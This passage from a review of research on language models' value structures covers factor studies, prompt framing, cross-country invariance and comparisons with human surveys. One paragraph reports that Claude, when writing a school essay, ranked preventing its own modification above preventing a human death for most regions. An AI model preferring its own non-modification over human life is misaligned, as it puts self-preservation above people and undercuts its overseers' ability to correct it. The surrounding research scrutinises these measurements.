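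Ye and colleagues report that the factors form a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following. This is less surprising than it looks, because it is close to Schwartz's opposition between openness and conservation, and the prompts had already told the models to take up positions all around his circle. Averaging each model's 21 rows would isolate the differences between models, but it would leave only 33 rows for 123 values. Those rows would also not be independent, since seven of the models are Qwen 1.5 in different sizes and another seven are Llama 2 or versions of it that others trained further.

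### How well the five factors hold up

All five alphas pass the usual threshold of 0.7, but the researchers removed some values partly to achieve this. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Social responsibility includes at least 40 values, so its alpha of 0.96 implies an average correlation among them of at most about 0.36. Rationality has the lowest alpha, but its four values correlate slightly more strongly, at about 0.39 on average. Social responsibility also includes accuracy, knowledge and professionalism, which have little to do with fairness or empathy, so it may partly reflect how many good qualities of any kind the scoring model detected in a reply.

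For a stricter test, Ye and colleagues derived the factors from half of the measurements and fitted them to the other half. Their system's CFI was 0.68, well below the customary threshold of 0.90. Schwartz's four broad values scored 0.56 and his ten narrower ones 0.23, which the researchers take as evidence that their system fits better. But their system had the worst RMSEA of the three, at 0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11. This index measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom. Schwartz's theory was also at a disadvantage, because a program had assigned the 123 values to his categories by similarity of wording. If the researchers split the measurements at random, both halves contained nearly every model and every prompt.

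The paper also compares each model's scores on two sets of questions, one designed to provoke harmful replies. The average correlation within models was 0.87, which the paper presents as evidence that the value structure is consistent. But the correlation compares each model's profile of scores across the two sets, so it shows only that value priorities are stable.

The factors carry some information about behaviour. A simple classifier using models' five scores correctly predicted which of two models was safer on a separate benchmark in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent using Schwartz's four broad values. These figures have margins of 9 and 15 points respectively, so they are weak evidence that the new system is better.

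No independent team appears to have replicated the five factors with new models, prompts and scoring. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to derive a value system from language models, which found three factors: competence, character and integrity. It placed both accuracy and efficiency under competence, whereas the five-factor system places accuracy under social responsibility and efficiency under rule-following. Ye and colleagues criticised how the earlier study collected its values but included its list among their sources. The two studies therefore shared some vocabulary but arrived at different factors.

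### Thirty-five people and 140 statements

Both studies described so far derived their factors from models alone, whereas Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, derived factors from people and then compared models with them. They asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from "extremely important" to "extremely unacceptable", with a fixed number of places in each. Using Q-method, which groups respondents who rank things alike, they found three shared viewpoints, defined by 22, eight and five people.

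Twelve models then ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures. For each model and temperature, the researchers made a three-dimensional map of the statements and aligned it with a map based on the three human viewpoints. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and randomly placed statements score about 0.1. The table shows six of the models, with results at temperature 0 before the slash and at 0.7 after it. "Agreement between runs" is the average correlation between a model's repeated rankings.

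| Model | Agreement between runs | Similarity to the human map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.37 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.28 / 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 / 1.00 | undefined |

GPT-5.1 had the highest similarity, at 0.372. A second measure, which correlates the distances between statements on the two maps, never exceeded 0.176. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the rankings varied too little to produce a map.

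Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can be very consistent and still organise values differently from people. However, the human map shows how viewpoints differ between people, while a model's map shows which statements change rank when the same model repeats the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changes its ranking, so its map shows only tiny fluctuations, which need not resemble human disagreements.

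As a secondary check, the researchers avoided this problem by comparing each model's average ranking directly with the three human viewpoints. They took each model's highest correlation with any of the three, and the median was 0.14 and the maximum 0.33. These low correlations concern priorities, and they also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1 at temperature 0, the model's new average ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.10.

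### Can 35 people serve as a reference?

A sample of 35 is normal for Q-method, which is used to identify distinct viewpoints, not to estimate how common they are. The three viewpoints changed little when the researchers left out one person at a time, with average correlations of 0.95 or more. This is a mild test because 34 of the 35 people remain each time, but the correlation for the third viewpoint still fell to 0.75 once.

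The larger problem is the sample, which the researchers recruited through personal networks. Thirty-one participants were under 35. The full group lived in 22 countries, but only six people listed English, the language of the statements, as a native language. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a reference for this sample and set of statements. The statements also cover values unevenly, with 42 about concern for equality and justice and none about stimulation, humility or power through wealth, so the study cannot test Schwartz's full circle.

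Some of the human rankings are also hard to believe. The third viewpoint places the principle that people shouldn't destroy others' property out of anger in the bottom column. The first viewpoint puts a statement that a society tolerating widespread hunger is failing morally in the same column. Some participants may have rated the wrongdoing itself "extremely unacceptable" when they were supposed to rate the principle. The viewpoints' names are confusing too, since the one called "Liberty & Accountability" ranks care for the vulnerable highest and puts holding people accountable for benefiting from unjust systems at the bottom.

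Sorting and mapping a second group of people in the same way would show how much similarity to expect between humans. Without that comparison, we can't say whether a model's score of 0.37 is good or bad.

### Why the three sets of factors differ

The three studies differ in almost everything that determines a factor.

| Study | Rows behind the factors | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | rate statements about oneself |
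| Ye and colleagues | 693 combinations of model and prompt | advise a user |
| Zheng and colleagues | 35 people | rank moral principles |

The tasks also determine which differences can appear. A model that agrees with everything will stand out when it rates statements one by one, but not in a forced ranking, where every respondent has the same average. Claims to inner experience can shape a model's answers to a questionnaire about feelings. They are much less likely to affect the advice study, because Ye and colleagues instructed the model writing the questions to avoid any that might prompt a reply such as "I am an AI model and do not have…".

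The three studies could therefore all be right even though they found different factors, and similar factor names wouldn't show that they agree. Researchers could check whether the factors are related by giving the same models all three tasks and comparing the models' positions. The published data don't allow this because only GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in all three studies.

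## What changes when the prompt changes

Researchers can keep the respondent fixed and vary the *prompt framing*, which includes the question's wording, the answer format, the language, the stated task and the assigned identity. Some of these changes shouldn't affect the answers of a respondent with settled values, while others might be a reason to answer differently.

| What changes | Example | Reason to answer differently |
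|---|---|---|
| Wording | "rate your agreement" becomes "say how far you agree" | none |
| Order and format of the options | 1 means "disagree" in one version and "agree" in another | none |
| Language | an English item appears in Arabic | little, if the translation is good |
| Conversation topic | the questionnaire follows a chat about chess | little |
| Deployment context | the choice is part of writing a news article | possibly a good one |

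Most studies of prompt changes compare a model's average scores or rankings rather than the factors behind them. They therefore provide evidence about value priorities but very little about value structure, which can change independently of priorities. Rozen and colleagues did compare structures under five prompts, but those prompts also changed the source of variation between rows of the data.

### Wording and instructions

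Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 44-item Big Five inventory in 2,500 versions, which combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. For each choice, such as English or lower-case letters, they compared the model's average score on each trait with its average under the alternatives. Only 7 of the 135 differences exceeded 0.15 points on the five-point scale.

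About 3 per cent of the versions gave outlying profiles, and nearly all of those combined digits as labels, a descending scale and Arabic or Chinese text. The average for each feature did not show this problem because it also included hundreds of versions in which that feature caused no distortion.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) also tested combinations of several prompt changes, but compared their effects with the effect of the persona. Thirteen open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered as five different personas. Each item appeared in 625 versions per persona, combining five phrasings of the persona description, five instructions, five wordings of the item and five sets of option symbols. The researchers measured the distance between two versions by how far the answer probabilities had to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the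 other. Moving all the probability from 3 to 4 counts as a distance of 1. On the Big Five, the average distance ranged from 0.5 to 1.05, depending on the model.

In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Even at 14 billion parameters, these supposedly harmless changes explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of persona did. That result depends on the personas, though. The researchers concede that their personas may reveal little about the traits, and personas that showed the traits more clearly would probably have had a larger effect.

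The two studies can easily be reconciled because a trait score averages eight to ten items, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out, whereas Schwager and colleagues looked at items one by one. Factor analysis also uses single items, but an equal shift for every persona doesn't affect the correlations between items. The factor structure changes only if a rewording affects some personas more than others, and five personas are too few to estimate the correlations under each wording.

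### The order and format of the options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Changing the format could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

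Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly, through a hiring task. GPT-4o wrote 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist, and the models rated them. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a normalised scale, but shifted the preference on acceptance of hierarchy by only 0.015. Assigning the model the role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach made a clear difference on three of the six cultural dimensions. A single stability score for a model would hide these differences between dimensions.

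Changing how answers are elicited can also make a pattern disappear. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they assign to replies in various scenarios. Questionnaire items meant to measure the same value received similar scores, but the probabilities showed no such grouping. Human ratings of the same replies did group by value, so the scenarios don't explain the difference. This kind of grouping is closer to value structure than an average score is, but it shows only whether related items get similar scores, not whether those scores rise and fall together across respondents.

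### Languages and countries

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 21 questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in another language differed from the English scores by 5 to 20.2 per cent of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Arabic training text may contain more religious material, in which case the difference would come from what the model has learned and not from a translation error. The study did not examine whether the relations among the subscales also changed.

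Asking models to play a person taking a psychological test also changes their scores. Xie and colleagues added this instruction because the models gave usable answers to only 70 per cent of the questions without extra instructions. It raised the rate to 90 per cent and shifted scores by an average of 3.3 per cent where they rose and 2.1 per cent where they fell.

Naming a country in the prompt is a more direct way to ask for its values. Khan and colleagues tested this *steerability* with 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. The ratio fell to 1.94 when software optimised the prompt on half of the questions. The human figures are presumably national averages, and one person's answers would also be further from those averages than the averages are from each other.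 So a ratio of 1.94 is only weak evidence that the models failed, though 6.14 is hard to explain this way.

Khan and colleagues' test of *extrapolation* addresses structure more directly. The models filled in Geert Hofstede's survey of six cultural dimensions on behalf of 65 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. When they used only a few, the agreement was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result isn't specific to language models. Each model also answered for only 13 of the countries, so some of the grouping may reflect differences between models.

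### An early dispute about consistency

In 2024, two teams came to different conclusions about whether models answer questions about values consistently. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, had 21 models chat briefly about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess before answering a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They measured *ipsative stability* by correlating a respondent's ranking of the ten values after one conversation with its ranking after another. They measured *rank-order stability* by comparing personas on each value, checking, for example, whether Gandalf still scored as more benevolent than another character after a chat about chess.

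Without a persona, the best models largely kept their rankings of values, with ipsative stability of 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen 72B. Many other models scored far lower. With personas, rank-order stability never exceeded 0.50, whereas psychologists have measured 0.57 in children between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 in adults between 20 and 28. The models had the easier test, since a change of topic should alter a persona less than eight years alter an adult.

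Longer conversations made the personas less distinct. Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43 because its personas drifted towards a common profile. Its ipsative stability, which measures whether each persona keeps its own ranking of values, hardly changed, so that measure alone would not have revealed the drift.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) were more optimistic in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended replies. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent, and about as consistent as people on the two comparisons that included human participants. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 0.46 a complete reversal,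 the average inconsistency within a topic was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3 70B. The chat models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

The scale favours models over people because it uses a model's probabilities but only a person's final answer. A person who switches from "yes" to "no" gets the maximum score, while a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 60 to 40 per cent gets only a small fraction of it, even though its preferred answer has also switched.

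Kovač and colleagues disagree with Moore and colleagues less than it seems. They also found stable rankings in some models without personas, and their least stable results came from assigning characters to models, which Moore and colleagues did not study. Neither team compared the correlations among values across framings.

### Factor fit after different conversations

Rank-order stability is informative about value structure only when it is high. If every persona kept its exact rank on every value, the rank correlations among the values would be the same after any conversation. If personas change rank, the structure may or may not change. For example, two personas could swap ranks on both benevolence and power, and the two values would remain opposed.

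Kovač's team has since tested newer models and added measures of structure. On the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, rank-order stability reaches 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B. The team also fits factor models to the answers of 50 personas in each of nine settings, most of which involve different conversations. The highest average comparative fit index (CFI) of any model is 0.845, below the usual threshold of 0.90.

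The fit varies widely between settings. One model on the leaderboard has a CFI of 0.91 after conversations about chess and 0.47 in another setting. Another model's CFI ranges from 0.24 to 0.85. But the CFI of a dummy entry, whose rank-order stability is about zero, ranges from 0 to 0.72, so much of this variation could be noise. Failed calculations probably contribute too. In one setting the dummy's CFI is exactly 0 and its two error measures are exactly 1, which suggests that the team gives failed analyses the worst possible fit scores.

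This is the closest to a direct test of structure across conversations, but it leaves out two important comparisons. The team fits a separate factor model to each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, so the CFI can't show whether the trade-offs between those groups persist. The team also fits each setting separately, so two settings could both fit well with quite different loadings. Detecting this would require a test of measurement invariance.

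### The case for coherent utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about stability, arguing that language models form coherent value systems that become more pronounced in larger models. Instead of asking models for ratings, they asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), who re-examined the claim in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, report that the original experiment covered about 500 outcomes and 23 models.

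Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' choices between outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility and allows for random variation around it. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more reliably the language model should choose the outcome with the higher one. If the gap is 1 and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1, it should choose that outcome 84 per cent of the time. A single set of utilities can fit a language model's choices only if those choices are reasonably consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it usually prefers A to C.

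The fitted utilities stayed consistent when the question was translated into seven languages, when its capitalisation, phrasing or option labels changed, and when unrelated text was placed before it. This is good evidence that priorities are stable under superficial changes. However, coherence in this sense describes one model's choices and does not show which values rise together across respondents.

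Khan and colleagues questioned the widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option and found unequal values, as Mazeika and colleagues had. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" every time. The forced choices may still reflect a slight leaning, since Khan and colleagues ran each comparison in both directions, which should cancel out any tendency to favour the first option. But a leaning that appears only when the model can't give a neutral answer is much weaker evidence of a deep bias.

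### Five deployment contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's stable choices stayed stable when it had a task to do. They added one line before each question to state the task and one line after it to instruct the model to reason within that task. The tasks were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog (video diary) script. A fifth, "neutral" condition contained only the question. Unlike a persona prompt, these lines did not ask the model to be someone else. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (pieces of text) before choosing A or B.

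Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments. In the first, they compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. In the second, they compared 50 outcomes from six domains, including human lives, money, animals and the AI's own survival. The models saw each pair many times in both orders.

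| Model | Country comparisons that changed, out of 60 | Comparisons of an outcome's rank that changed | Outcomes that changed rank at least once | Median factor for exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12% | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17% | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29% | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 18% | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33% | 70% | 3.68 |

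Llama 70B's results differed significantly between country contexts in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 per cent), each of which tested one trait in two contexts. They differed significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons (10 per cent) when the prompt was paraphrased, and in 8 of 150 (5 per cent) when the temperature changed. At the usual significance level, 5 per cent of comparisons would differ by chance alone, which can't plausibly explain the 22 differences between countries. But if the tests were independent, chance would produce three or more paraphrase differences in about one experiment out of five, so there is no clear sign that paraphrasing had any effect.

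Context also shifted the models' apparent regional bias. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North, but Qwen, Mistral and Claude leaned towards the Global South on the four matters of taste. The gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries changed by 1.9 places between contexts, compared with 0.4 on the factual traits.

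### Stable rankings and unstable exchange rates

In the second experiment, the rankings of the 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts. Yet on average across the five models, 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both figures can hold because, with 50 items, a correlation of 0.96 still allows a typical shift of about four places. For example, nuclear war can stay near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's near the top while outcomes in between change places.

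The 60.8 per cent figure is also the most dramatic measure, because it includes any outcome that changed significantly in at least one of ten comparisons between contexts. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9 per cent were significant. Both figures measure how often a change was detectable, not its size, which averaged only 2.5 places.

Some of the small shifts involve sensitive choices. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. The least stable domains included human life, animals and self-preservation, while world events such as nuclear war and mass extinction were the most stable.

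Trhlik and colleagues also calculated *exchange rates*, which express how much one outcome is worth in terms of another. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's. If saving a life has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1.5, the life is worth two such payments. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

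Ratios exaggerate differences when the denominator is small. If the utility in the denominator rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the exchange rate falls to a third of its value, though the model may make almost the same choices. This probably explains many of the extreme cases, where rates changed by a factor of 20 or more. Random error would also produce some difference between the largest and smallest of five estimates, even if the context had no effect, so the figure of 2.47 should be compared with repeated estimates from a single context. With money as the denominator, which avoids the smallest utilities, the value of a human life still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

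Priorities change a lot in individual trade-offs, but the broad ranking stays much the same. Neither experiment tests value structure, because five models are far too few respondents for a factor analysis.

### Why a neutral prompt is a framing

When a prompt states no task, the model still has to infer who is asking, why, and in what style to answer. Trhlik and colleagues found that their neutral prompt produced formal, essay-like reasoning and the most hedged language of all five contexts. In the country experiment, every model leaned further north under the neutral prompt than its average across contexts. In the utility experiment, the neutral rankings were the second most divergent, after those for Reddit.

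An earlier audit that used only a bare question therefore sampled one unusual context rather than an average of the contexts in which people use the model. A bare question also doesn't specify whom the model should answer as. When Plisiecki and colleagues told 50 models to answer as an average human being, the models' answers were much more alike than under the neutral prompt.

### Unstable values or different tasks

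One explanation for Trhlik's results is that the models have no stable values, and each context produces a different set. Another is that their values are stable but the tasks differ. A journalist with unchanged values might pick one example for a news article and another for a Reddit post because the readers are different. A model's choices may likewise depend on the kind of text it has been asked to write. Trhlik and colleagues say that their study cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

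The direction of the shifts fits the second explanation. All five models moved towards the Global South for the vlog, which suggests that they have learned similar expectations about the genre. The shifts on factual questions are harder to explain this way. A country's life expectancy does not depend on who is reading, yet 31 per cent of the comparisons on factual traits changed significantly between contexts. A difference in task also cannot explain what Khan and colleagues found, because reversing the options does not change the task.

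It would help to ask the model separately for its own choice and for the choice that best suits the article. If only the second changed with the context, the model's values would look stable. This distinction may matter little to a newspaper that uses a model to write articles, because readers see the choice either way. It would also be useful to have the same people make these choices as writers of a news article and of a vlog, and compare their answers with the model's.

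### How to test the factors directly

A direct test would have the same respondents answer the same questionnaire in every framing. For example, 200 personas, described without reference to their values, could each answer the 57 items of the PVQ-RR in the five contexts that Trhlik and colleagues used. Each context would have five paraphrases, each run twice, and every item would appear in a fresh conversation. A few reversed items would help detect a tendency to agree.

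The analyst should build a separate response table for each context, with one row per persona. Combining the contexts in one table could create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose benevolence and tolerance are uncorrelated within each of two contexts, where each has a variance of 1, but both averages are two points higher in the second context. In a combined table with equally many rows from each context, the two values correlate at 0.5, only because the second context raised both.

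The next step is to extract factors from each table, compare their loadings and test for measurement invariance. The correlations among the factors need to be compared separately, because the trade-offs between values could change even if the loadings stay the same.

To judge the differences between contexts, the analyst would make the same comparisons between repeated runs, which show the effect of chance, and between paraphrases of one context, which show the effect of wording. The differences between contexts would show that context affects the structure only if they are clearly larger than those between runs and between paraphrases. To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst should resample whole personas, keeping all of a persona's answers together.

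With personas as rows, the results would describe how a model represents different people under each framing, not how models differ. The test would take about 570,000 answers per model, which is a lot for a questionnaire study but less than half the number of choices Trhlik and colleagues collected.

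## Whether the structure holds across countries and population groups

An analyst can run the same tests on populations instead of prompt framings, for example by comparing personas from Ghana and Sweden. Real Ghanaians and Swedes have also answered value surveys, so the analyst can compare the model's results with theirs. People's answers don't pass every test of measurement invariance either, so the human standard is lower than one might expect.

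### How value questionnaires fare among people

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Almost all the values also passed the first two levels of invariance, which require the same factor pattern and the same loadings across groups. Researchers can therefore compare how values relate to one another in different countries.

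Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, which are harder to find. *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) tested a forerunner of the PVQ-RR in eight countries and found exactly equal intercepts for only 10 of the 19 values. For the other nine, two countries' averages might differ only because people in one country find a portrait easier to agree with.

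The statisticians Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed a test that tolerates small differences instead of requiring exact equality. Approximate equality may be enough for meaningful comparisons, according to *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (2018). When researchers applied this test to the same eight-country data, all 19 values passed.

The World Values Survey's value indices have a weaker record. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises the debate and cites Alemán and Woods, who warned in 2016 that these indices lack even the first two levels of invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The cultural map's axes may therefore not describe the same dimensions in poorer countries.

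Christian Welzel, who helped to create the map, and colleagues answered in 2021 that researchers make too much of such failures. They argued that two countries can fail a test of equal loadings even if nobody misunderstood a question, because the highest possible correlation between two statements depends on how many people agree with each. If half the people in a country agree with one statement and 95 per cent agree with another, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who agrees with the first also agrees with the second. In a country where half the people agree with each, it could reach 1. They added that countries' scores on such indices still relate to other national figures as theory predicts. Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that factor models for ordered answer categories can handle answers that crowd at one end of a scale, and that relating the scores to other figures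 already assumes the scores are comparable.

On value structure, Meuleman and colleagues have the stronger case. An index can predict national outcomes even if answers to its questions aren't correlated within any one country, and factor analysis tests whether they are. But the arithmetic still matters for language models, because their simulated respondents often give the same answer.

If intercepts differ between two real populations, a faithful simulation should reproduce the difference and therefore fail the test for equal intercepts. Failing an invariance test counts against a model only if data from the real populations pass it.

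### Three ways to get a group wrong

A simulated group can have the wrong average level, too little spread, or the wrong relations among its values. The table shows each error separately, using four people who rate tradition and security.

| Respondents | Tradition | Security | Average of each | Standard deviation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
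| Wrong level | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Too little spread | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong relations | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

Only the last error changes the value structure. Nearly all research on simulated populations concerns the first two.

### Simulated Britons

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran invariance tests on simulated people, though not with a values questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini impersonated about 300 Britons for each of four questionnaires. The prompt gave only an age, a gender and, in three of the four studies, an ethnicity. The mix of these traits was close to that of a representative British sample. The researchers averaged the answers across three wordings of the prompt.

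The first questionnaire, the Climate Change Perceptual Awareness Scale (CCPAS), has 15 items about the effects of climate change that people notice in daily life: effects on their feelings, temperature, water and drought, and media coverage. The second asks how competent people feel with computers. The researchers developed the other two, on shame about using AI and anxiety about AI, by factor-analysing simulated answers before recruiting any people. Each cell below gives the comparative fit index (CFI) for the same pattern, equal loadings and equal intercepts, in that order.

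| Questionnaire | Real and simulated people | Simulated men and simulated women |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change awareness | 0.894, 0.853, 0.762 | 0.827, about 0.82, 0.640 |
| Competence with computers | 0.953, 0.937, 0.906 | 0.954, 0.953, 0.932 |
| Shame about using AI | 0.980, 0.972, 0.961 | 0.993, 0.995, 0.994 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.962, 0.956, 0.949 | 0.972, 0.970, 0.967 |

The intended four factors of the CCPAS fit the simulated answers poorly on their own, with a CFI of 0.827. They also fall short when the researchers analyse real and simulated people together, so the comparison fails at the first level. But the model is not the only one at fault. Subtracting the simulated group's excess misfit from the joint figure leaves about 45 per cent of it with the 316 real respondents. That would put the people, too, over the study's limit on the other main fit index, the RMSEA. (The calculation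 is rough, because the researchers used rescaled χ² values, which don't add up exactly.)

The gender comparison involves only simulated people, 156 men and 166 women. Requiring equal loadings hardly changed the fit, but requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI to 0.640. A simulated man and a simulated woman with the same overall awareness therefore tended to answer particular items differently. Real men and women may do the same, but Cipriani and colleagues did not run this test on the real respondents, so the result can't be counted as an error of the model.

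The abstract reports full invariance across gender in the simulated data, but only the two AI questionnaires clearly have it. For the computer questionnaire, requiring equal intercepts across gender lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) by 0.021, about twice the usual limit.

The AI questionnaires also did best in the comparison of real and simulated people. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a model reads items in a more standard way than people do, so factors derived from its answers generalise well. Selection probably helped too, because the researchers had built these questionnaires from items that grouped cleanly in the simulated answers, so they were bound to fit the simulated group.

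Simulated answers can fit a questionnaire's structure well while reflecting very little about the people being simulated. For the computer questionnaire, each simulated person had the age and gender of a real one, so the researchers could correlate their scores. Every simulated subscale correlated most strongly with the same real subscale, problem solving. For example, simulated communication scores correlated more strongly with real problem-solving scores (0.35) than with real communication scores (0.30). The model seems to have inferred a single level of confidence with computers from each person's age and gender and used it for every subscale.

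### Whose averages the models match

The evidence on averages is much better for values. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey answers of 2,012 people in Singapore. They formed 98 subgroups, each defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and asked models to answer 214 questions as a typical member. On the 48 subgroups they kept for testing, GPT-4.1 gave the subgroup's most common answer 57.4 per cent of the time.

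Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) seven small open models on the most common answers of the other 50 subgroups. Average accuracy on the test subgroups rose from 45 to 62 per cent. However, the models could have improved without learning to tell the subgroups apart. On 49 of the questions, all the subgroups had the same most common answer. A model that learned only the most common answer in Singapore as a whole would improve on all of these questions and on many others.

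Before fine-tuning, the models did worst on older, Malay and Indian personas. Among subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, the average error ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 of the scale before fine-tuning and from 0.145 to 0.215 afterwards, so the gap between the lowest and highest shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning widened the disparity in the size of errors because they measure the gap as a share of the largest error. That share rose from 26 to 33 per cent because the errors fell for every subgroup.

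Wightman and colleagues compared the default answers of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They gave the models no personas. The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education and higher incomes. Country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variation in how close individuals were to a model, at least as much as 15 social traits explained together.

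On a scale of closeness from 0 to 1, Sweden and Bulgaria were 0.09 apart on average. The widest gap for any social trait, between Protestants and Muslims, was 0.05. To check whether countries differ only because some have more graduates or more religious people, the researchers reweighted the national samples to give them a similar social make-up. The differences between countries hardly changed.

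The choice of questions mattered more. On the 21 items from a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, country explained much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the survey's broader questions, which cover topics such as same-sex couples, may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media.

Closeness is also an imperfect sign of shared values. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average scores, and both tend to choose the midpoint of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

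### When societies look too similar

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured the level and spread of ratings separately. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how acceptable 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations each. Four models estimated each society's average rating on the same scale, from −2.5 to 2.5. The study covers norms of behaviour, which are more specific than values.

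| Model | Spread between societies, relative to the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average shift in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 |

Societies differed less than half as much in the models' ratings as in the survey. Within a society, the models' ratings of the scenarios were more spread out than people's, so the smaller differences between societies were not simply due to the models using less of the scale.

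The low correlations are a more serious problem than the narrow spread. A forecaster who is unsure how societies differ should keep the forecasts close together. To minimise the squared error, the ratio of the forecasts' spread to the real spread should equal the correlation between the forecasts and the real values. With a correlation of 0.27, the ideal spread is 27 per cent of the real one. By this rule, the models' estimates are too far apart given how weakly they correlate with the real values.

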